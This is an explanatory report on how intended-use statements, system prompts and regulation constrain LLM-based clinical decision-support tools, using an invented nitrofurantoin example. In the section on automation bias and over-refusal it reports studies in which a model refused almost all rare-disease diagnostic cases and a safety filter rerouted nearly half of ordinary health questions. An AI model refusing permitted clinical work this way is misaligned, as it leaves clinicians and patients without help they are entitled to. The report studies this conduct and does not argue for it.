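# Designing intended-use and system-prompt constraints for clinical decision-support AI

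## What are intended-use statements and system prompts?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating such tools, traces it back to the expert systems of the 1970s. Most decision support is routine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentions alerts and reminders, order sets for particular conditions, patient summaries and documentation templates in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). More recently, developers have built decision support on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and respond to written input with text.

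An LLM will try to answer almost any question, including many that the tool's maker never tested. Makers therefore constrain these tools, largely with two short texts. An intended-use statement describes the purpose, users, patients and setting for which the maker offers the product (European law calls this the "intended purpose"). A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before any user input. Clinicians can read the intended-use statement but usually do not see the system prompt.

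### Rules and language models

A rule-based system issues an alert when a specified condition is met. One of FDA's examples is a flag for low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* describes how clinicians and developers turn clinical knowledge into rules, evaluate them and then validate them in clinical settings, usually over several rounds. A clinician who doubts an alert can trace the logic behind it. But a rule does not account for context that nobody wrote into it. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, most alerts in current record systems are irrelevant to the patient, and clinicians tire of them.

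The digoxin rule is safer than a tool built on an LLM in one respect, because it cannot offer an opinion on chest pain. *A roadmap for medical large language models* explains that LLMs process free-text notes and can discuss a whole case in conversation. The same ability takes them beyond the job they were bought for. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on this problem in February 2026. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, summarises the discussion and is not MHRA policy. It warns that AI systems may show capabilities beyond their validated scope and that a manufacturer's intent "does not always determine the LLM's output".

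The way clinicians use a model can also change over time. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) describes "tier creep", in which a clinician starts with a low-risk task, such as drafting a summary, and gradually brings the model's output into clinical reasoning without noticing that the task has changed.

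### An antibiotic question

A general practitioner (GP) in England might ask a decision-support tool whether the antibiotic nitrofurantoin would suit a 74-year-old woman with a bladder infection and poor kidney function. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a standard measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 38 millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. The kidneys carry nitrofurantoin into the urine, where the infection is, so when the kidneys work badly, less of the drug gets there and side effects become more likely.

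Suppose that a company sells a tool for questions of this sort. Its intended-use statement, invented here for illustration, might run:

> This software gives prescribers in UK general practice information on whether an oral antibiotic suits an adult with reduced kidney function. It uses the patient's latest eGFR, allergies and current medicines, and shows the matching passage of UK prescribing guidance. The prescriber reviews this information and makes the decision. It is not intended for patients who are under 18, pregnant or on dialysis, for suspected sepsis, or for calculating doses.

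And its system prompt, also invented:

> You support prescribers in general practice. Answer only questions about whether an oral antibiotic suits an adult with reduced kidney function. Use only the patient data and guidance supplied with the question, and quote the eGFR limit from that guidance. If the eGFR is missing or more than three months old, say so first. Set out the options with reasons for and against each. Do not tell the prescriber what to do. Do not calculate doses. If a question falls outside this purpose, say so and stop.

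When the GP submits the question, the software assembles one long text for the model. It puts the system prompt first, then adds the patient's age, eGFR with its date, allergies and other medicines from her record. A mistake at this stage can affect everything that follows. For example, if the eGFR of 38 dates from a bout of dehydration last year, the model's answer may be wrong even if it is well reasoned.

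Next the software searches a library of guidance and adds the passage that best matches the question. For nitrofurantoin, the choice of passage can reverse the answer. The UK safety notice *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014) sets the minimum eGFR at 45, with cautious use for three to seven days in certain patients between 30 and 44. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service restricts that exception to uncomplicated lower urinary infections with suspected or proven multidrug resistance, when the benefit outweighs the risk. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe (2020), sets the minimum at 60, so a patient with an eGFR of 50 could receive the drug under the UK limit but not under New Zealand's.

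US product information also has a limit of 60, but for creatinine clearance, a related but different measure. *Myth Busting in Infectious Diseases* traces that figure to small studies from the 1950s and 1960s with inconsistent methods, and *Nitrofurantoin treatment and prophylaxis for recurrent urinary tract infections in women* cites newer retrospective data that support use above 30. All of these numbers are very likely in an LLM's training data. If the search returns nothing useful, the model may well give one of them, and a prescriber could not easily tell which country it came from.

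Once the UK passage has been added, the model generates its reply. A good reply for this patient gives the limit of 45, notes that her eGFR of 38 is below it, describes the exception for resistant infections, and lists what else the GP might consider, rather than just answering yes or no. Deterministic code, meaning conventional software that always gives the same output for the same input, then checks the reply. One check might compare the limit quoted in the reply with the limit in the retrieved passage, and another might withhold the reply if the record has no recent eGFR. A reply that passes appears on the screen, ideally beside the eGFR, its date and the guidance, so that the GP can compare them before deciding.

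The deployed configuration is the tool as clinicians use it, made up of the model, system prompt, data sources, software checks and interface. Testing the model alone would miss the stale blood result and the New Zealand guideline.

### What each text controls

The intended-use statement affects what people and institutions do. UK law defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer puts on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material, and MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) adds that an objective observer must be able to work it out from such documents. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a cautious label to cancel broader claims in its advertising. MHRA asks for four elements: what the software does and where it fits in the clinical pathway, the patients, the users, and the environment in which they use it. If the manufacturer leaves the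 patient group vague, MHRA assumes the widest possible group, and the manufacturer needs evidence of safety and effectiveness for everyone in it.

Failing to meet that requirement can delay authorisation. One of MHRA's case studies concerns software to help GPs detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. The maker's test data came from specialist radiographers at a single centre, with patients aged 43 to 79, and nobody had tested the software with GPs. The maker had to run a new investigation and narrow the statement to patients aged 45 to 75, which delayed authorisation by two years. Later changes to a statement also need review by the approved body (the organisation that assesses the device) where one is involved, according to the NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*. In the United States, decision-support software that passes four legal tests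 falls outside device regulation, but FDA still recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, including the intended clinicians and patients.

The system prompt changes which replies the model is likely to give. For intensive care, Devanand and colleagues suggest instructions such as not to provide dosing or treatment decisions and to state explicitly when evidence is weak. They want output to be advisory rather than directive, meaning that it does not tell the reader what to do. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon without any clinician noticing, so the product can easily drift away from its intended-use statement. The MHRA calls one version of this "function creep", in which new features accumulate until the evidence no longer matches the purpose.

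Neither an intended-use statement nor a system prompt guarantees that a tool will be used only as intended. If the GP's next patient is nine years old, the GP can still enter a question about them, even though the intended-use statement excludes children. The system prompt makes the model likely to decline, but not certain to, because an LLM can follow an instruction in one reply and miss it in another. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought simple disclaimers insufficient for this reason and favoured technical guardrails, such as restricting replies to predefined uses.

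### The order of preference for risk controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks safeguards of unequal strength in order of priority. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains this order with examples from hardware. The maker should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur, as with a single-use device that nobody can physically reuse. Where that is impossible, the maker adds protective measures, such as covers against electric shock, barriers or alarms. Information for safety, which includes warnings, contraindications, instructions and training, comes last. The maker must then verify that each control works and estimate the risk that remains.

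Applied to the antibiotic tool, the order looks roughly like this.

| Constraint | Place in the order |
|---|---|
| The tool has no connection to the prescribing system, so it cannot place an order | Safe design |
| Code withholds the reply if the record holds no recent eGFR | Protective measure |
| The system prompt instructs the model not to calculate doses | Protective measure, if tests show that the model complies |
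| A line on the screen reminds the GP to check the date of the eGFR | Information for safety |
| The intended-use statement excludes pregnant patients | Information for safety |

System prompts do not fit neatly into the categories in the standard's third edition, published in December 2019. A prompt is not information for safety, because the user does not read it. It does fit BSI's description of a protective measure, because it lowers the probability of a harmful reply. But unlike a lead apron, which stops radiation in the same way every time, a prompt does not work consistently, so its place in the middle of the order depends on measurements of how often the model follows it.

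An intended-use statement gives clinicians information, which is the weakest class of risk control. Restricting the intended use is also a decision by the maker about the product. BSI describes this as a fallback for when further risk control is impracticable and the benefits do not outweigh the remaining risk. The maker may then modify the device or exclude, say, a vulnerable group of patients; otherwise the risk stays unacceptable and development must stop. Such a restriction removes those patients from the product's official purpose but does not physically prevent its use on them.

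On-screen warnings are easy to overrate. BSI counts alarms as protective measures, but *Risk minimization*, a guide from the medical-device consultancy Johner Institute, classifies a pop-up about two interacting drugs as information. The guide's stricter classification seems right for a message that the GP can dismiss with a click.

### Automation bias and over-refusal

Every arrangement that leaves the decision to the clinician assumes that the clinician will check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them.

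Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both kinds of error in a simulation. They gave 120 medical students in their last two years of study nine prescribing scenarios, each containing one drug that was clearly unsafe for the patient. Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the researchers set the system to flag a safe drug instead of the unsafe one, the students missed the unsafe drug in 78% of scenarios and left out the safe drug because of the false alarm in 64%. They made these errors even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and should always be double-checked, and the system included a reliable drug reference. The percentages do not carry over to experienced doctors using an LLM, because the study tested students using rule-based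 alerts. The failure of the warning is more worrying, because an intended-use statement is mostly a warning at the bedside.

Over-refusal is the opposite problem, in which the tool declines or defers a request it should have answered. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 1,122 rare-disease cases. They told the model it was a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist physician and asked for ten ranked diagnoses. It refused 1,115 of the cases, while two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none.

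The refusals were empty replies, blocked before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the clinical role and asked more neutrally, 104 of the 1,115 cases got an answer. A company building a diagnostic tool on that version of the model could have done little about the refusals by editing a prompt, because the block came from the supplier's safeguards. The result describes the model as of mid-2026, and suppliers often adjust such filters.

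*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5 Deployment* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested the public version of the same model with 500 ordinary consumer health questions in June 2026. The safety filter rerouted 48.6% of them to an older model, including 27 of the 30 that contained the word "cancer". Rerouting is milder than refusal because the older model may have answered well. Anthropic has since changed the safeguards.

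Over-refusal can also start in the tool's own system prompt. The invented prompt above forbids the model to calculate doses. The British exception for patients with an eGFR between 30 and 44 depends on the course lasting three to seven days. A model that treats course length as part of dosing could therefore decline to discuss the option the GP most needs to hear about. The developer could add a sentence permitting questions about duration, but would then have to retest whether the model still declines to calculate doses.

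## When does the law treat a clinical AI tool as supporting rather than replacing a clinician?

US law has no single test for whether software supports or replaces a clinician, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lists four criteria for decision-support software. A function that meets all four is not a medical device, and its maker can sell it without going to FDA. A function with a medical purpose that misses any of them is a device, and its maker may need FDA's permission before selling it. The company UpDoc obtained that permission for an LLM product in December 2025, for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

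FDA (2026) published guidance on 6 January explaining how it interprets the criteria, and reissued it on 29 January. The statute is binding, but the guidance only describes the agency's current thinking.

### The four US criteria

| Criterion | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Using a potassium result from the patient's record | Interpreting an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace |
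| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using symptoms, practice guidelines or approved drug labelling | Making a diagnosis from sources that nobody can verify |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranking the treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Giving a definitive diagnosis or an instruction |
| 4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | Showing how the patient's results match a guideline | Raising an alarm for sepsis |

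Criteria 1 and 2 concern the input data. A single test result counts as medical information, so the antibiotic tool described earlier could use an eGFR from the record. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. FDA accepts a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor count as a pattern, even if the software only flags a possible irregularity and suggests follow-up tests.

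These rules matter for LLMs because many accept images as well as text. A tool that summarises a radiologist's written findings can be exempt from FDA oversight, but one that examines the scan cannot. A maker who wants the exemption would therefore be wise to block image uploads instead of asking clinicians not to use them.

An LLM that answers from its training data may also fail to meet Criterion 2. FDA expects information such as guidelines and studies to be independently verified, reliable and free of important omissions. If the antibiotic tool works from the current drug labelling it retrieves, its source is easy to identify, but a kidney-function limit generated from training data has no such source.

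### One recommendation or several

Criterion 3 is the part of the statute that comes closest to distinguishing software that supports a clinician from software that replaces one. FDA reads it as covering software that gives a professional information and options, but not a specific output or directive, and that is not meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. The software may present the options as a ranked list.

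Software that gives only one recommendation still fails the criterion. Since January, however, FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, gives the maker less security than the exemption does, because the product is still legally a device and FDA can change the policy without going to Congress.

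FDA gives seven examples of outputs that it would not regulate, each paired with at least one close variant that it would. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, using the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA's oversight applies. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, classifies the first version as having one clinically appropriate output. That classification seems generous, since a doctor can often choose among several antibiotics for the same infection.

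The guidance does not specify who decides that only one option is appropriate, or when. A conventional program might name a single drug only under conditions its maker fixed in advance. An LLM could find one suitable drug for one patient and four for the next. If it names just one drug each time, the second answer omits three reasonable alternatives, and the leniency would not seem to cover it. Listing the options with reasons is the safer design for a maker who cannot prevent such omissions.

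The status of documentation tools is also unclear. FDA has previously treated some software that helps with clinical notes as administrative support, which does not have to meet the four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, welcomes the new example of software that drafts a radiology report but finds FDA's view of the wider range of documentation tools still unclear. This matters in practice because a small change to its prompt can make a note-taking tool start proposing diagnoses.

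### Urgent decisions and patient-facing tools

Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. FDA adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. Until this year, the agency also counted urgency against software under Criterion 3. Faruq and Deoras confirm that it has dropped that reading but kept urgency under Criterion 4. The change has little practical effect, because failing Criterion 4 is enough to make the software a device and also makes it ineligible for the leniency for single recommendations.

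FDA's examples show how a change of time frame can alter the result:

- Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can benefit from the leniency. Software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot.
- A tool may recommend one care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury.
- A tool may estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. FDA would regulate one that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements.

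FDA does not give a cut-off between 24 hours and "future" for deciding whether software is time-critical. For example, it treats software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, though a doctor might have days to respond. The antibiotic tool's intended-use statement excludes suspected sepsis, which is medically sensible and also helps keep the tool from being treated as time-critical.

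The exemption depends on the user as well as the time available. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, because Criterion 3 covers only health professionals. Under separate policies, FDA does not enforce the device requirements for some of these products. But if a clinic put the antibiotic tool on its patient website, the tool would lose its exemption even if its output stayed the same.

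### What the clinician must see

Under Criterion 4, the maker must intend the professional to be able to check the basis of a recommendation and to decide on their own judgement. FDA recommends four kinds of information for this purpose, though makers may use other methods that achieve the same end:

1. the intended use, including the intended professional and patient group
2. the data the software needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have
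3. a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the software, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies
4. the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including anything missing or unexpected.

The first three can go in the labelling. Only the fourth has to appear in the output, and it is probably the most useful when the clinician is making a decision. In one of FDA's examples, a tool lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether the record lacked any expected data. FDA also warns against information overload and wants the most relevant information first.

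An LLM's maker cannot trace each reply through explicit rules, as the maker of a digoxin alert could, but FDA does not require this. It accepts a summary of the general approach, such as machine learning, at a level of detail that suits the user. The professional needs enough information to judge the recommendation. For the antibiotic tool, that would be the kidney result with its date and the passage from the drug labelling, which a GP can compare without knowing how the model works. A fluent paragraph of reasoning from the model is less useful because the GP would have to check that as well.

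A weakness of the criterion is that it concerns what the maker intends to make possible. FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets it, but a maker does not generally have to prove that busy clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment could also check the alerts, but wrong ones still misled them.

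### Two versions of the same advice

Suppose that the maker of the antibiotic tool offers it to clinics in the United States, with US drug labelling in place of the British guidance. A doctor asks about nitrofurantoin for the same 74-year-old woman. Here is one possible reply, invented like the earlier examples:

> Creatinine clearance is 41 mL/min, based on a blood test on 3 November. US labelling lists a clearance under 60 as a contraindication to nitrofurantoin (passage below). Other options for an uncomplicated bladder infection include fosfomycin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The record shows no sulfa allergy. It contains no urine culture and no recent potassium result, and potassium matters for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

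And here is another:

> Do not prescribe nitrofurantoin. Prescribe fosfomycin.

Both replies use the same ordinary test result and the same labelling, so both versions of the tool meet Criteria 1 and 2. The longer reply gives options and leaves the choice to the doctor, which satisfies Criterion 3. It also shows the result, the source and the gaps in the record. If the labelling covers the other items on the FDA's list, a tool that answers this way should be exempt.

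The short reply is a directive, so it fails Criterion 3. The leniency for single recommendations does not apply, because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole might also suit this patient. The reply also fails Criterion 4, because it gives the doctor nothing to check. A tool built to answer like this is a device, even though both replies could easily lead to the same prescription.

Other changes to the longer reply would also affect its status.

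| Change | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| The tool names only fosfomycin, with its reasons, because nothing else is suitable | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| The tool sends the reply to the patient | A device, unless one of FDA's other policies spares it from enforcement |
| The tool advises on immediate treatment for suspected sepsis | A device under FDA's oversight |
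| The tool also analyses a microscope image of the urine | A device under FDA's oversight |

The law classifies the function the maker offers, so one stray directive among thousands of replies would probably not turn an exempt tool into a device. But a maker whose own tests regularly produced the short, directive version would struggle to argue that the tool only offers options. The line "Do not tell the prescriber what to do" in the invented system prompt therefore has a legal purpose as well as a clinical one.

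### How regulators infer intent

All four criteria depend on what the software is "intended" to do, and the maker does not decide that alone. Under the federal regulation on intended use, intent is objective, and FDA can infer it from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A company's knowledge that doctors use its device in some other way is not enough by itself to show that it intends that use.

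JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal bulletin on the January changes, similarly warns that labelling, claims or functions that suggest time-critical use or reliance on unvalidated data can bring low-risk products under FDA oversight. As in the UK, an advertisement promising "the right antibiotic in seconds" would undercut a label that describes the antibiotic tool as "for information only". So could a screen that showed one drug beside a large "prescribe" button and hid the alternatives behind a menu.

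Conversation makes a tool's intended use harder to determine. A doctor may begin with a general question about kidney function and antibiotics, then add patient details, and finally ask the model what it would do. The replies can become more directive at each step without any change to the product. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises companies to consider realistic outputs and interactions as well as their own claims when assessing whether a function is a device. For an LLM tool, this means testing whole conversations, including ones in which the clinician presses for an answer.

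### FDA's risk grid

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that use AI to generate text or other content. The paper states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance", proposes no change of policy and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. The January guidance is unchanged. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the two frameworks overlap but do not match exactly.

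The paper is still useful because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a grid. One axis is the software's activity, and *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four levels of it.

| Level of activity | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information for someone to weigh | A risk score for future cardiovascular events |
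| Informational, action-directing | Steers someone towards a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without a clinician's supervision | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

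The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. In FDA examples given by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin or on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though all three are only information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

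*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, which assesses the probability and severity of harm. In her view, harm becomes more probable as the software gains autonomy because there is less oversight to catch its mistakes. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong, which the activity axis does not measure.

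FDA is considering whether patient-facing tools should rank higher, because patients may be less able than professionals to spot a bad answer. It is also asking whether tools for generalists should rank higher than tools for specialists. Measurement and laboratory functions might also rank higher, because users often cannot verify a number themselves. For tools that advise whether to seek care, FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as harms.

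The paper treats directiveness as a continuum. Hall Render reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", "should" or "consider". This is slightly at odds with the January guidance, where several of the examples that FDA leaves alone are outputs "for an HCP [health care professional] to consider". Makers may rely on such wording to stay out of regulation today, but it probably won't help much if FDA adopts the grid.

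Many makers of health software add a line such as "talk to your doctor". Commentators differ over how firmly the paper rejects this. Innolitics reports that the line does not make an action-directing output less directive. Hall Render reports FDA as saying that it "may not" do so, and Crowell & Moring describes the matter as one FDA is still considering. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), reads the paper as Innolitics does and calls that position correct, which is telling because a business federation might have preferred the weaker reading. None of these commentators reports that FDA would accept the line as a remedy. The line leaves the advice unchanged, and a patient told to double an insulin dose tonight may well do so before seeing a doctor.

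The Chamber also argues that FDA has not said what makes an output non-directive, only what doesn't, so two companies could place similar products differently. It fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead makers to base their designs on the categories instead of the risks. It also opposes treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default, because a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That last argument is sound, but the grid can largely accommodate it because the two tools already differ in directiveness and consequence.

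A more basic gap is that the grid does not determine whether a product is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes this and adds that the grid is not matched to the three existing device classes or to particular levels of evidence. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. The agency has now received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

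### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its intended purpose is medical, and the manufacturer's materials define that purpose, as they do in the UK. Leaving the final decision to a doctor does not remove the software from regulation. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered a program that helped doctors prescribe by checking for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. It held, under the law that preceded the Regulation, that a function using a patient's data for these checks was a medical device, even though the software did not act on the body.

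A tool that gives the longer of the two antibiotic replies would therefore be exempt in the United States but a medical device in the EU. Under the Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa at least. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in all three classes.

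AI devices that need such an assessment must also meet Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The EU imposes this requirement on software that is regulated as a device, whereas in the United States a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to take software out of device regulation.

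Article 14 does not yet apply to these devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, provides for a delay to 2 August 2028.

British practice is closer to European than to American practice. The invented intended-use statement ends its description of the antibiotic tool with "The prescriber reviews this information and makes the decision." That sentence shows the MHRA where the software fits in the clinical pathway, but the tool would still be a medical device because it uses a patient's data to inform treatment. A phrase like "supports clinicians" would not be enough as a statement of purpose, because it leaves out the patients and the setting.

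### Developers' terms of use

A company that builds a clinical tool on someone else's model must also comply with the model developer's terms. These terms are contracts, so a company that breaches them could lose access to the model even if no regulator acts. Developers revise their terms often, and the versions compared here date from 2025.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. A tool that gives a doctor options easily meets both terms.

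Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats healthcare decisions and medical guidance as high-risk. A qualified professional must review the output before anyone finalises it or passes it on, and the company offering the service must disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic says these requirements apply to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. They therefore cover a patient-facing chatbot but may not cover a hospital's internal tool for doctors.

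Google's terms for the Gemini API, which developers use to connect their software to Gemini models, were the strictest of the three. They prohibited use in clinical practice, use to provide medical advice, and any use that a medical device regulator oversees or must approve. These bans applied even if a doctor reviewed the output. Under those terms, the antibiotic tool could not have used the service, even in a form that FDA would exempt.

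OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a professional's involvement, whereas Google's API terms prohibited clinical use altogether. Complying with these contracts does not determine a tool's legal status. A tool could meet OpenAI's terms by having a doctor review every reply and still count as a medical device under US law, for example because it analyses scans.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In a Utah pilot, an AI system can replace the clinician in renewing some prescriptions. The state announced the agreement with the company Doctronic in January 2026. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them and excludes controlled substances. The patient answers the system's questions about their health and medicines, and the system decides whether to renew, referring uncertain cases to a doctor. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before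 they take effect. After that, the system can issue renewals in the class without a doctor's prior approval.

The system starts at the supervised level of FDA's grid and moves to the autonomous level for each drug class after that class's 250th renewal. The consequences of an error vary with the drug. A renewal is usually safer than a first prescription because the patient has already tolerated the medicine, but their health may have changed since. For instance, a woman who takes nitrofurantoin to prevent bladder infections may have lost kidney function since her doctor first prescribed it.

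Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but not federal device law. A function like this one would not qualify as exempt decision support under the four criteria, because it deals with a patient instead of a health professional and makes the decision instead of recommending one. After the first 250 renewals, no clinician has to review the basis for the decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.

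## What failures does testing find, and which kind of constraint suits each?

A failure pattern is a kind of error that recurs across test cases and that a developer can describe well enough to test for again. Failure patterns are more useful to the developer than an accuracy score because the cause of an error largely determines which constraint could prevent it. For example, telling a model to be careful will not help if it is wrong about what a tablet contains. Two studies, one of medication reviews in English general practice and one of cancer decisions, describe failures in enough detail to look for causes.

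### Medication reviews on NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had to find medication problems that needed action and propose what to do. It had coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no free-text clinical notes and no reference source such as the British National Formulary, the standard UK guide to medicines.

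The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred of them met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a fixed rule that flags a known hazard such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller in someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred met no indicator but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and recent GP contact. The last hundred, half of whom the model had flagged as needing action, came from the wider group of patients without an indicator. The researchers excluded 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277.

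One clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged whether each problem the model raised was real, whether it had missed any, and whether its proposed action was right. The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem needing action. The model had flagged all of them, along with 12 of the other 71, so it correctly identified whether a patient had a problem needing action in 95.7% of cases.

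The result looks much worse when reviews must be correct in every detail. The model identified exactly the right problems in 121 of the 206 patients and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. Adding the 59 patients it correctly left alone gives 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

Even this result may be too favorable, because the clinician could see the model's output while judging it. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, its answers varied. They calculated that a typical rerun would match the clinician's yes-or-no verdicts only 87.8% of the time, and they attribute the gap of about eight points to the output swaying the clinician. Automation bias can evidently affect a tool's evaluation as well as its use.

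The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate, a specialist drug, without suggesting that the GP consult the specialist |
| Standard guidance applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Recommended restarting all four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure had stopped nine months earlier |
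| Misunderstanding of how UK care works | 30 | Treated ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as an accidental duplicate, though no single tablet provides the intended 3.75 mg |
| Factual error | 25 | Stated that Monomil XL, a brand of a heart drug called isosorbide mononitrate, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Recommended that a woman with severe obesity stop the combined contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

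Factual errors made up only 14% of the failures, so a better-informed model would still have made most of these mistakes. A clinician estimated that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without review, and that 43.5% would cause mild harm. In one potentially severe failure, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, in a 76-year-old woman without considering that it might be controlling her heart rate.

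The system prompt included warnings about some of these errors. It explained that duplicate prescriptions are often a deliberate way to reach a dose, and it told the model to consider whether the patient was receiving palliative care. The model still made both kinds of mistake. Nobody tested the model without those two warnings, so they may have prevented other errors.

Other parts of the prompt probably made things worse. It required specific actions and ruled out vague advice or a referral to a specialist with nothing else. The researchers wanted to stop the model from answering every case with advice to see a doctor, but they acknowledge that this wording may have added to the overconfidence. The prompt's example of a good answer also began "Stop verapamil immediately", though for a different reason from the one in the potentially severe case. That could be a coincidence, but a developer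 would be wise to change the example and test again.

### Cancer decisions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 questions. Of these, 1,586 came from US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guidelines, and each asked for the next step at one point in a guideline. The other 419 came from published reports of colorectal cancer, where the "correct" answer was the treatment the patient's doctors gave.

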